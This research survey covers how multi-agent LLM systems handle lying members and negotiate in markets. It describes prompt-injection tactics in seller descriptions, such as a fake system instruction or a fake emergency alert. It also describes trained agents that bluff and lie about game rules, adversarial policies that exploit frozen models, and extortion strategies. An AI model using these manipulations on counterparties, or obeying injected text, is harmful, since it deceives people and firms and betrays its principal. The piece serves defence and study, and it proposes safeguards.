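*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents on a task that gave them no reason to prefer one answer to another. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it saw the others' proposals and reasons, made its own proposal, and voted on whether to stop. A group succeeded if two thirds of its agents voted to stop when all the honest agents held the same number, and that number was one of the honest agents' starting numbers.

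In 600 runs without liars, only 41.6% of groups succeeded within 50 rounds. Qwen3-14B succeeded more often than the smaller Qwen3-8B (67.4% against 15.8%), and groups of four did better than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%). Merely warning the Qwen3-14B agents that liars might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Ordinary software could have solved the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

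The researchers then added between one and four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Groups succeeded even less often, mainly because they ran out of time; they seldom settled on an invalid number. The set-up may explain much of this, because the liars were told they would win if the deadline passed without agreement. If four liars refused to vote to stop, the group could finish before the deadline only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. The liars also had to send everyone the same message, so they could not use the trick that defeats a group of three.

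A classical filter can restore agreement. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) set a similar task for 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B. Before each agent saw the others' numbers, software removed the highest and lowest, as many from each end as there were liars. The share of runs that ended in agreement rose to 100%, from 10% with two liars and from 30% with four, though each figure comes from only ten runs. Removing six numbers from each end also worked every time with zero, two or four liars, so the defender doesn't need to know exactly how many there are.

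After this filtering, every remaining number falls within the range of the honest agents' proposals, so liars cannot drag the group outside it. A median resists a few extreme ratings for much the same reason. However, the liars in this experiment pushed towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter. Liars who stayed inside the honest range could evade it and perhaps keep the others from settling on one number. The filter also works only on values that can be put in order, so a panel could use it on estimates of how many errors a translation contains, but not on written arguments.

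*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapted the filter to answers in words. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to three that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. In the test with the newest model, four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three adversarial agents worked on mathematics competition problems. With the filter, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93%. When they instead trusted the confidence that each sender reported, it fell to 10%, because the adversaries claimed to be completely certain.

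Three adversaries among seven agents exceed the one-third limit, but the result doesn't contradict the theory, because an agent can check a mathematical solution for itself, while B has no independent way to check what A told C. The method also doesn't guarantee that honest agents end up with the same answer. In this test, the four honest agents had nothing to gain from the exchange because they all answered every problem correctly at the start. An immediate majority vote would have been right every time.

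### Talking before voting

The adversaries in that experiment gave wrong answers but didn't tailor their arguments to persuade. A persuasive liar might do more damage. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Amayuelas and co-workers in which one adversary in a three-agent debate lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues found more resistance in their own tests, although their standard model, GPT-4o, is also from 2024. When three of five agents colluded, the group gave wrong answers to 28.3% of the questions it otherwise got right. Only 3.3% of honest agents that started with the right answer gave it up. Most of the damage therefore probably came from how a coordinating agent turned the final responses into one answer. A strict majority vote would have been worse, since three colluders out of five can win every time.

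A lying agent may do harm without being unusually persuasive. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of three agents in which one held false information. When the others disagreed with that agent, they adopted its answer no more often than any other dissenter's. It did harm because it dissented more often. Its influence also depended on when it spoke. Debate was never significantly better than a comparable majority vote, and on ethics questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models tested.

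Honest agents can also mislead one another. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents often gave up correct answers to agree with others. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested groups of three copies of a small open model on 2,400 questions, comparing debate with having the same agents reconsider their answers without seeing each other's. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than an initial majority vote, but it led to unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reconsidering alone.

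Batra and colleagues also made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the agents that would later change their answer had already settled on the new one, compared with 22% when they reflected alone. Much of the reasoning that followed the messages therefore came after the decision. Over twelve rounds of debate, the value of three agents' opinions fell close to that of one independent opinion. Claims about a sender's track record swayed the agents more than claims about its profession, so a liar could also use a false reputation to persuade them.

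A group could expel liars if its members could recognise them, and hidden-role games test this ability. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf with eight agents, two of them werewolves. The villagers' side won ten games, and twenty ended without a winner. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the others judged it. By the paper's counts, 57% of these judgements were correct. But speakers had labelled 72% of the judged statements deceptive, so calling every statement a lie would have been more accurate. Villagers suspected the seer, an ally who can learn other players' roles, more than they suspected the werewolves (54% against 46%).

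Agarwal and colleagues don't name the model they used, and their figures conflict. In one place werewolves deceive in 31% of turns, and in another they label 56 of their 74 statements deceptive. The games are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do. They also don't show how agents respond to false accusations, which a liar could use to get an honest member expelled. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) extends the method by measuring how an accusation changes observers' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused.

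### When agents should vote

Agreement matters when several parties must act on one decision, as when they jointly hold money or keep a shared record. If the manufacturer is only deciding whether to accept the translation, it doesn't need an agreement protocol, because it can collect verdicts from several checkers, weigh them and decide for itself.

Many questions don't require a vote. A program can check whether a file has the right number of pages and arrived before the deadline, and every agent that runs it on the same file will get the same result. When the agents need to agree but any option will do, such as which of them sends the payment, a fixed rule is better than a discussion, which may stall. Ordinary code should also count the votes, break ties and decide when to stop.

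A vote makes sense when a question calls for judgement and the members have separate evidence, as they may when deciding whether the Japanese reads well. Members should give their verdicts before discussing the question. To prevent copying, each member can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its verdict, then reveal the verdict once all the fingerprints are published. An agreement protocol can then ensure that all honest members count the same set of votes.

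The verdicts should also follow a fixed format. Xu and colleagues found that honest agents' free-text explanations varied so much that a filter based on similarity of meaning couldn't pick out misleading explanations. A stricter format reduced the spread of the honest answers about twentyfold.

Discussion can still help weak members. In one test by Lee and colleagues, exchanging and filtering answers raised a small open model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 43% to 60%, and the stronger agents also improved slightly. A panel could therefore vote before and after discussion and keep both results, so that an outsider can see which agents changed their votes.

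The panel also needs a rule for what happens to the money if it never decides. With ten members and seven votes needed, four bribed members can block a decision by staying silent. If the money then goes back to the manufacturer, a manufacturer who expects to lose has a reason to pay for their silence, and so does a translator who delivered a worthless manual if the money goes to the translator instead. Splitting the money still leaves a reason to bribe, because the side that expects to lose would rather have half than nothing.

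## Manipulation in bargaining and markets

A dishonest translator does not need to bribe a panel if it can talk the manufacturer's agent into a bad deal. But some pressure on a buyer is legitimate, because bargaining means trying to change what the other side will accept. A firm that wants to protect its agent therefore has to decide which kinds of influence to guard against.

### When influence becomes manipulation

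Suppose a translator's agent wants the manual job at $900. It might do any of these things:

- claim that another customer has offered $950 for the same week, when nobody has
- claim an award for technical translation that it never won
- send its offer within a second, because it knows that the buyer's agent usually takes the first offer to arrive
- refuse, truthfully, to work for less than $900

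Inventing the customer and the award is dishonest, the refusal is fair, and the fast reply is harder to judge. Each of four common definitions of manipulation gets at least one of these cases wrong.

| | False statement | Bypasses reasons | Exploits a known bias | Harms the principal | Fails once explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff about a rival offer | Yes | No | No | If the buyer pays more | Yes |
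| Fabricated award | Yes | No | Not necessarily | If a better translator loses the job | Yes |
| Reply timed to arrive first | No | Yes | Yes | If a better offer was on its way | Yes |
| Hard but truthful refusal | No | No | No | Yes, compared with a softer seller | No |

A definition of manipulation based on false statements misses the fast reply, because the seller says nothing untrue. One based on bypassing reasons covers the fast reply, because replying first isn't evidence of a good translation. But it misses the fabricated award, because a buyer who believes in the award and pays extra for it is reasoning properly from a false premise. One based on exploiting a bias misses the bluff, which would work on a perfectly rational buyer. One based on harm to the principal would count the truthful refusal as manipulation and leave out a fabricated award that happened to lead the buyer to the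 best translator.

A better test is whether the influence would still be effective if the agent and its principal understood it. A counterparty that uses influence that fails this test is manipulating the agent, and hidden instructions are the extreme case. A seller who admitted that the other customer didn't exist would lose its leverage, and a firm that knew why the offer came so quickly would tell its agent to wait. The refusal works just as well when the buyer understands it, so it isn't manipulation.

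"Relies on" doesn't require a conscious plan. A model that uses a tactic because its training rewarded it is still manipulating. A seller that answers quickly only because it has a fast server isn't manipulating, though the buyer may lose just as much. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a platform that sells its top positions to the highest bidders. The platform and the sellers both profit from an AI shopper's preference for early entries without any agreement, and the platform need not know that the preference exists. Defences should therefore work without proof of what a seller intended.

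The hardest case is a false claim about one's own limit, such as "$900 is my lowest price" from a translator who would take $700. This claim fails the test, yet experienced human negotiators expect such claims and discount them. Companies are still working out what their agents may do for a client. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

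### Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers tried several manipulative tactics in a simulated market (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Each customer had an assistant agent and each business had a service agent. Assistants could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. One version of the market sold Mexican food and another sold contractors' services. The small market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the medium one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses and ran each experiment five times.

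Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order that lacked any of these was worthless to the customer:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants outdoor seating and the dishes cost $20 on average, an $18 order from a suitable restaurant gives a utility of 40 − 18 = 22, while a $15 order from one without outdoor seating gives −15. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

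The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three small open models. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the highest possible welfare. When the assistants used an ordinary text search, the commercial models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores the extras.

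When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini contacted them all, but that didn't improve its choices. An adversary that floods a registry with useless entries could therefore harm buyers even if they never pick one.

To test manipulation, the researchers changed what some businesses wrote in their descriptions.

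| Tactic | Text in the description |
|---|---|
| Authority | Invented awards and certificates, such as a Michelin listing |
| Social proof | Invented reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers |
| Loss aversion | Warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants |
| Basic prompt injection | A fake system instruction to always choose this restaurant |
| Strong prompt injection | A fake emergency alert that rivals were closed or under investigation |

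Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini mostly did too, although the strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two of the open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable to injections, and businesses that used injections often received all the payments. Those two open models also paid more to businesses that invented awards and reviews. The third open model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases to show much about its vulnerability. The businesses could not change their text after a refusal, so the results provide little evidence about how the models would respond to a seller who keeps trying.

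Subtler wording also affects agents. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that the descriptions providers write for their own tools change which tools agents select. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of marketing cues in money. If an agent chooses a $105 product with a "bestseller" badge as often as the same product at $100 without one, the badge is worth $5 to the seller. The agents responded to some cues and not to others. Their pattern of responses differed from people's but was partly shared across models, so a seller who finds a cue that works on one model may be able to use it on others.

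### Taking the first offer

The most widespread weakness in Magentic Marketplace was accepting the first offer, which involved no false claims. Assistants did this 60% to 100% of the time, whichever model they ran on. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, both reached 100% in some tests. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but it was smaller for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third won 13%.

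A business's position in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini chose almost evenly among three identical businesses regardless of their order in the list. These models could apparently treat options fairly when they saw them together but not when offers arrived one at a time. If the offers were as alike as the businesses in the list, an assistant lost nothing by taking the first, so the percentages show how strongly the agents favored the first offer but not how much they lost by taking it.

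An agent that takes the first acceptable offer can choose badly when sellers differ. Suppose a careful translator reads the manual for ten minutes and then quotes $600, while a careless one quotes $950 after a second without opening the file. The agent will hire the careless translator every time. The careful one can't win by doing better work or charging less, because the agent pays before its offer arrives. It can only win by answering faster, which means not reading the manual. The careless translator can ask for nearly all of the $1,000 budget, because its offer only has to be acceptable.

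Later work has found related forms of the bias. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, treats it as a problem that a model must overcome before its preferences can be measured. In October 2026, *A Cue's Hidden Price* still found that shopping agents strongly favoured early options. Sellers' agents can have a similar problem. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes frontier models that fixate on current bids and fail to look for other buyers, and uses reinforcement learning to correct this.

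### Weak bargainers against strong ones

Even an agent that haggles may face one that haggles better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and homes for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. To measure what a weak agent costs its principal, the researchers took the prices from 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal and compared them with the prices that two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed on.

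| Weak model | Price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 | Price when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6% lower | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.9% lower | 1.1% higher |

Weak sellers sold for 9.5% less on average, which cut their profit by a much larger percentage. For example, a dealer who buys a car for $16,000 and normally sells it for $18,800 would make less than $150 instead of $2,800 if the price fell by 14.1%. Weak buyers lost less, partly because the usual price was already close to retail. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled on average only 6% below retail, so even a buyer who paid the full retail price would have paid only about 6.5% more.

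Some buyers lost money through their own errors. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Buyers with generous budgets bargained less, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller. Some told the seller their budget and then paid that full amount when the seller asked for it, even when it was above the retail price.

In a similar test by Anthropic, *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' real belongings, including a snowboard, in 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the company ran four versions of the market and in two of them randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus got better deals, and a survey afterwards suggested that those with Haiku hadn't noticed their disadvantage.

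Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) repeated the idea with books and re-ran the trading dozens of times. An agent's results depended more on its model than on its instructions, but the agents' main handicap was not knowing their principals well. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also found significant differences between model tiers in negotiations over supply contracts.

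Knowing what the other side wants doesn't necessarily get an agent a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, from price to colour. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Its written reasoning showed that it understood the list, but it didn't get better terms. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is an ideal deal, giving the list to the seller raised the buyer's average from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's went from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's drop may be chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. Sellers mostly used the list to please the buyer and asked for little in return.

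The final price depended far more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price, so an adversary that can name the first price may not need to understand its target. Requiring agents to state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted in return did not make the deals more efficient.

### A buyer trained to bargain

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to exploit this kind of weakness. They started with Qwen3-30B and rewarded it after each deal according to how much of the available gain it captured:

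reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

If a buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $26, the buyer scores 0.5 for a deal at $41, 0 for no deal, and −1 for offering more than the budget.

The model first learned to open with very low offers, which many sellers refused. It then learned to make some concessions, and finally to keep sellers talking while it pushed the price down. In one negotiation over a beauty product, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its whole $56 budget. The trained model opened at $10, rose to $25 and then $30, and said, "I can go no higher." It got the product for $30, with $26 of its budget left. The reward did nothing to discourage this kind of bluff.

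The researchers also told sellers to beg, to insult the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. Average rewards were:

| Seller | Trained 30B model | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Untrained 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.37 |

Begging reduced GPT-5.4's gains only a little, but insults wiped out most of them. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained model also earned a higher reward as a buyer than GPT-5.4 did (0.41 compared with 0.18). It closed fewer deals, however (75% compared with 91%), so a buyer who urgently needs a translation might prefer GPT-5.4 as the negotiator.

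Emotional language can work in the buyer's favour too. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) told buyers' models to express a particular emotion in each message. Anger and disgust won bigger discounts from GPT-5-mini, sadness and fear worked better on DeepSeek-V3.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to any single emotion. They also searched for effective sequences of emotions and found some that worked on all three models. Sellers in these experiments threatened imminent price rises and lied about demand or the product's condition. The paper attributes these tactics to its optimisation but describes optimising only the buyers, so the sellers' models probably produced them without special training.

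### Will better models solve the problem?

Some of these failures are becoming rarer. Sonnet 4.5 resisted tactics that worked on GPT-4o. In tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never exceeded its budget, while one small open model did so in a quarter of its negotiations. In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped an extreme clause into the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century. GPT-5.4 and a smaller open model, acting as sellers, both consistently refused.

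The same work found less progress on harder bargaining. Each of its 160 tasks had several terms to settle, such as price, delivery date and returns. Price only moves money between the two sides, but other terms can create value. If an extra week saves the translator $100 and costs the manufacturer $20, both can gain by agreeing to it. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually reached a deal, but across these and two open models, the average deal left 33% to 43% of the possible joint gain unclaimed. Gemini had the best overall score, 42.3 out of 100, though full marks also required an equal split. Average scores fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets. Newer models have since replaced all three commercial ones.

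Even if both sides used better models, the stronger model would still have an advantage. When two agents bargain only over price, one side's gain is the other's loss. A GPT-5.4 buyer earned 0.40 against the ordinary seller but only 0.18 against a seller that also ran GPT-5.4.

Still, unequal capability won't necessarily always favour one side. Bargaining skill isn't the same as general ability, since a trained 30-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones, and people who can't afford the best general model might still afford a good negotiator. Competition also limits how much a skilled negotiator can gain. If a translation costs $400 to produce and the buyer will pay at most $1,000, there is $600 to bargain over. If another translator offers equally good work for $550, only $150 is left, and no amount of persuasion should get the buyer to pay more than $550.

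Most likely, blunders will become rare and the better negotiator will keep a larger share of whatever gains competition leaves to be bargained over. The size of that share among current models is uncertain. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported on 5 December that researchers had compared five leading models in 15,000 negotiations, but it did not name the models or the winner.

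### What a buyer can do

A buyer can counter the first-offer bias without a better model. It announces a deadline, its software holds every offer until then, and the agent sees them all together in random order. If acceptable translators' prices are spread evenly between $500 and $1,000, the first offer costs $750 on average, and the cheapest of *n* offers costs

500 + 500 / (*n* + 1)

Three offers bring the average down to $625 and five to $583, so most of the saving comes from the first few offers. The saving disappears if one translator sends all the offers under different names. Sellers may also try to get the buyer to accept before the deadline by making offers that expire in minutes. A buyer who ignores these offers will miss a few real bargains, but sellers will then have less reason to set such short expiry times.

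A marketplace can impose the same rule on everyone who trades in it, though not on agents that trade elsewhere. A shared rule also spares careful sellers from having to answer within a second. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), agents bid for tasks and the winner pays what it bid. Agents have a reason to bid less than a task is worth to them, so the one that values it most sometimes loses, but in simulations the auction still captured most of the possible value.

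The buyer's agent should treat claims differently depending on whether it can check them. It can confirm an award with the organisation that gives it, using contact details found independently, but it should give no weight to a supposed offer from another customer, which it can't check. Software can help by reducing each offer to its price, deadline and verified qualifications before the model compares them. This also removes most persuasive wording, but it disadvantages translators whose strengths don't fit those categories.

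A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Ordinary code should enforce it, as it did in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament between different kinds of negotiating agents. But neither a $1,000 ceiling nor a valid mandate stops a buyer's agent from paying $1,000 for a $600 job. If the agent accepts any price below its limit, a seller can start high, come down $10 at a time, and sell within $10 of the limit.

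The limit should therefore fall whenever a better offer arrives. It's also safer to keep the owner's true ceiling from the model that negotiates, so that the model can't reveal the ceiling or treat it as a target. This is hard because people naturally put the ceiling in the request. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a person asking an assistant for a reliable sedan under $35,000, and the assistant contacts three dealerships' agents. Software would have to separate the ceiling from the rest of the request before the assistant starts negotiating. Even then, an opponent that has learned the buyer's rules could tailor its prices to them.

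These measures protect the buyer's money but don't help the two sides find trades such as the extra week. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) proposes a neutral model that takes confidential information from both sides and suggests a deal that binds them only if both accept. Strangers would first have to agree on who runs the model. Each would also have a reason to lie to it, since a translator who claims that meeting an early deadline costs $300 instead of $100 can expect more in return.

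## Opponents that learn to exploit a fixed strategy

A seller that learns how a buyer's agent bargains can set its prices accordingly, and an agent's habits are easier to learn than a person's. The manufacturer's agent responds to the same offer in much the same way every time, so a translator selling to the manufacturer can send the agent a hundred small offers and note which ones it accepts. If the translator knows which model the agent runs on, it can rent the same model, give it similar instructions and practise on the copy without the manufacturer noticing. Many other firms probably run that model too, so a tactic that works on one buyer may work on all of them.

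An attacker that can't obtain its victim's model can build a substitute. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes an attacker that learns to imitate its victim while training against it.

Freezing a model after testing is a safety precaution that can make it easier to exploit. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is standard practice in safety-critical systems, because further training could introduce new faults. But since a frozen model doesn't adapt, an attacker can treat it as part of the environment and learn to beat it by trial and error.

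### Measuring exploitability

An agent's exploitability is the difference between the highest average payoff any strategy can guarantee and the average payoff the agent's strategy gets against its worst opponent. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and the loser of each round pays the winner $1. A player who chooses all three equally often breaks even on average against anyone, and no strategy can guarantee more. The biased player does worst against an opponent who always plays paper, losing half the rounds and winning a quarter. Its exploitability is therefore 25 cents a round.

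The same player may have an excellent record. It wins 25 cents a round from people who always play scissors, so it would rank above the unbiased player in a tournament full of them.

Nobody can calculate a large model's exploitability exactly, because that would require finding the opponent that would do the most damage. Researchers instead train an attacker and treat the damage it does as a lower bound on exploitability.

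### Simulated robots and games of Go

Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies, which are ways of acting designed to make one specific opponent fail. The victims controlled simulated humanoid robots and had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker succeeded 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker succeeded 86% of the time, after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without the two touching.

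When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The same change made the runner worse against the normal blocker, which then won 78% of the time. The attacker had therefore been winning by influencing the runner through what it saw. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of the time.

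Retraining the runner against this attacker cut the attacker's success rate to about 10%, but a new attacker did at least as well as the first had before the retraining. A runner retrained only against the attacker could no longer deal with a normal blocker, and one retrained against both lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%.

Agents more skilled than these robots can also be exploited. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained their first attacker with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers then blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained a second attacker, using 14%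 as much computing power as KataGo's training.

The second attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects its mistake only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million. Human amateurs can nevertheless beat the attacker.

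In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Each protected well against the attacks it was built for, so the researchers trained new attackers.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the ring attack, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
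| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then the program | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Training the attacker that won 42% of games against the nine-round program took 26% as much computing power as training the program. Another attacker, trained with under 5% as much computing power as the program, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

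Go programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. In theory, an ideal version of this process leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Tseng and colleagues suspect that in practice an opponent with the same strength and approach explores too little, so the program learns a way of judging groups of stones that fails when the groups form rings. As with the biased rock-paper-scissors player, being stronger than almost everyone does not protect the program from an opponent that exploits this flaw. KataGo beats amateurs but loses to an attacker that amateurs beat.

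### Practising on language models

Language models bargaining over money have similar weaknesses. In one game from *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), two players divide 100 points. Each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves a gain of 40 points to share. If they don't agree, both get zero. The opponent ran on GPT-5.2. Software repeatedly varied the opponent's instructions, tried the variations against a fixed target and kept the most profitable. Nobody specified which tactics to use. The researchers then measured average gains over 20 games.

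| Target | Opponent's gain before practice | Opponent's gain after practice | Target's gain after the opponent's practice | Target's gain with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

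All six models accepted deals that were worse than walking away. GPT-5.2 looks safer in the third column mainly because it sometimes refused a deal. Its averages imply that it made a deal in 13 of the 20 games and lost about 20 points each time. One opponent wrongly claimed that a player's gain was the total minus its share, so a smaller share was better. In the other games, opponents posed as the organisers or invented technical limits on what the target could bid.

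Each target model wrote its own rules, shown in the last column, by reading its worst games and listing a few lessons, which the researchers added to its instructions. The rules worked against the opponent that had produced those games, but as in Go, this is an easier test than facing a newly optimised opponent. In preliminary results, most of the improved agents also did well against new opponents, while a minority needed more rounds of training. A reservation price of 30, enforced by ordinary code, would have prevented every loss in the table.

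A small model can learn to exploit a much larger one. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. In each round, the two models divided coins that were worth ten times as much to whichever model held the better rock-paper-scissors hand. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The large model was set to low reasoning effort, and it might have caught that particular lie with more reasoning.

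An attacker may not need to practise on the model it will face. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer to bargain, and it also did well against stronger sellers it had not faced in training.

### Extortion without deception

A counterparty can also exploit an agent by offering terms that the agent does best to accept. Suppose the manufacturer and a translator deal with each other every week in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The manufacturer cooperates by paying promptly and the translator by translating carefully, and each defects by not doing so. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing.

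For decades it seemed that neither player could force an unfair split in this game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one can, by choosing its moves at random with probabilities that depend only on the previous round. The extortion factor is the ratio between the two players' earnings above 1, the amount that each gets when both defect. For a factor of 3, the translator can use these probabilities:

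| Previous round | Chance that the translator cooperates next | Change from its previous move | Its earnings above 1, minus three times the manufacturer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the translator cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the manufacturer cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over many rounds its average must be zero, because the translator's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling for ever. The last column is always 26 times the third, so its average is zero too, whatever the manufacturer does. It follows that

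translator's average − 1 = 3 × (manufacturer's average − 1)

If the manufacturer always cooperates, only the first and third rows occur, and the translator cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. The manufacturer then earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 per round. The translator earns (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11, or about 3.73. Two honest traders would earn 3 each.

The manufacturer's best response is still to give in and always cooperate. The equation ties the two averages together, so the manufacturer can raise its own only by raising the translator's three times as much. If it always defects, the translator soon does the same and both earn 1. An agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to earn more will therefore drift towards full cooperation, as it did in every simulation that Press and Dyson ran.

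### When extortion fails

If the manufacturer refuses to cooperate, it earns 0.91 points less each round and the translator earns 2.73 less. This puts pressure on the translator only if it notices the loss and can change its strategy. Refusal achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, and much the same is true if the extortioner's software runs unattended.

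People often refuse to cooperate with extortionate opponents anyway. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with generous ones, which are not designed to earn more than their partner. The generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

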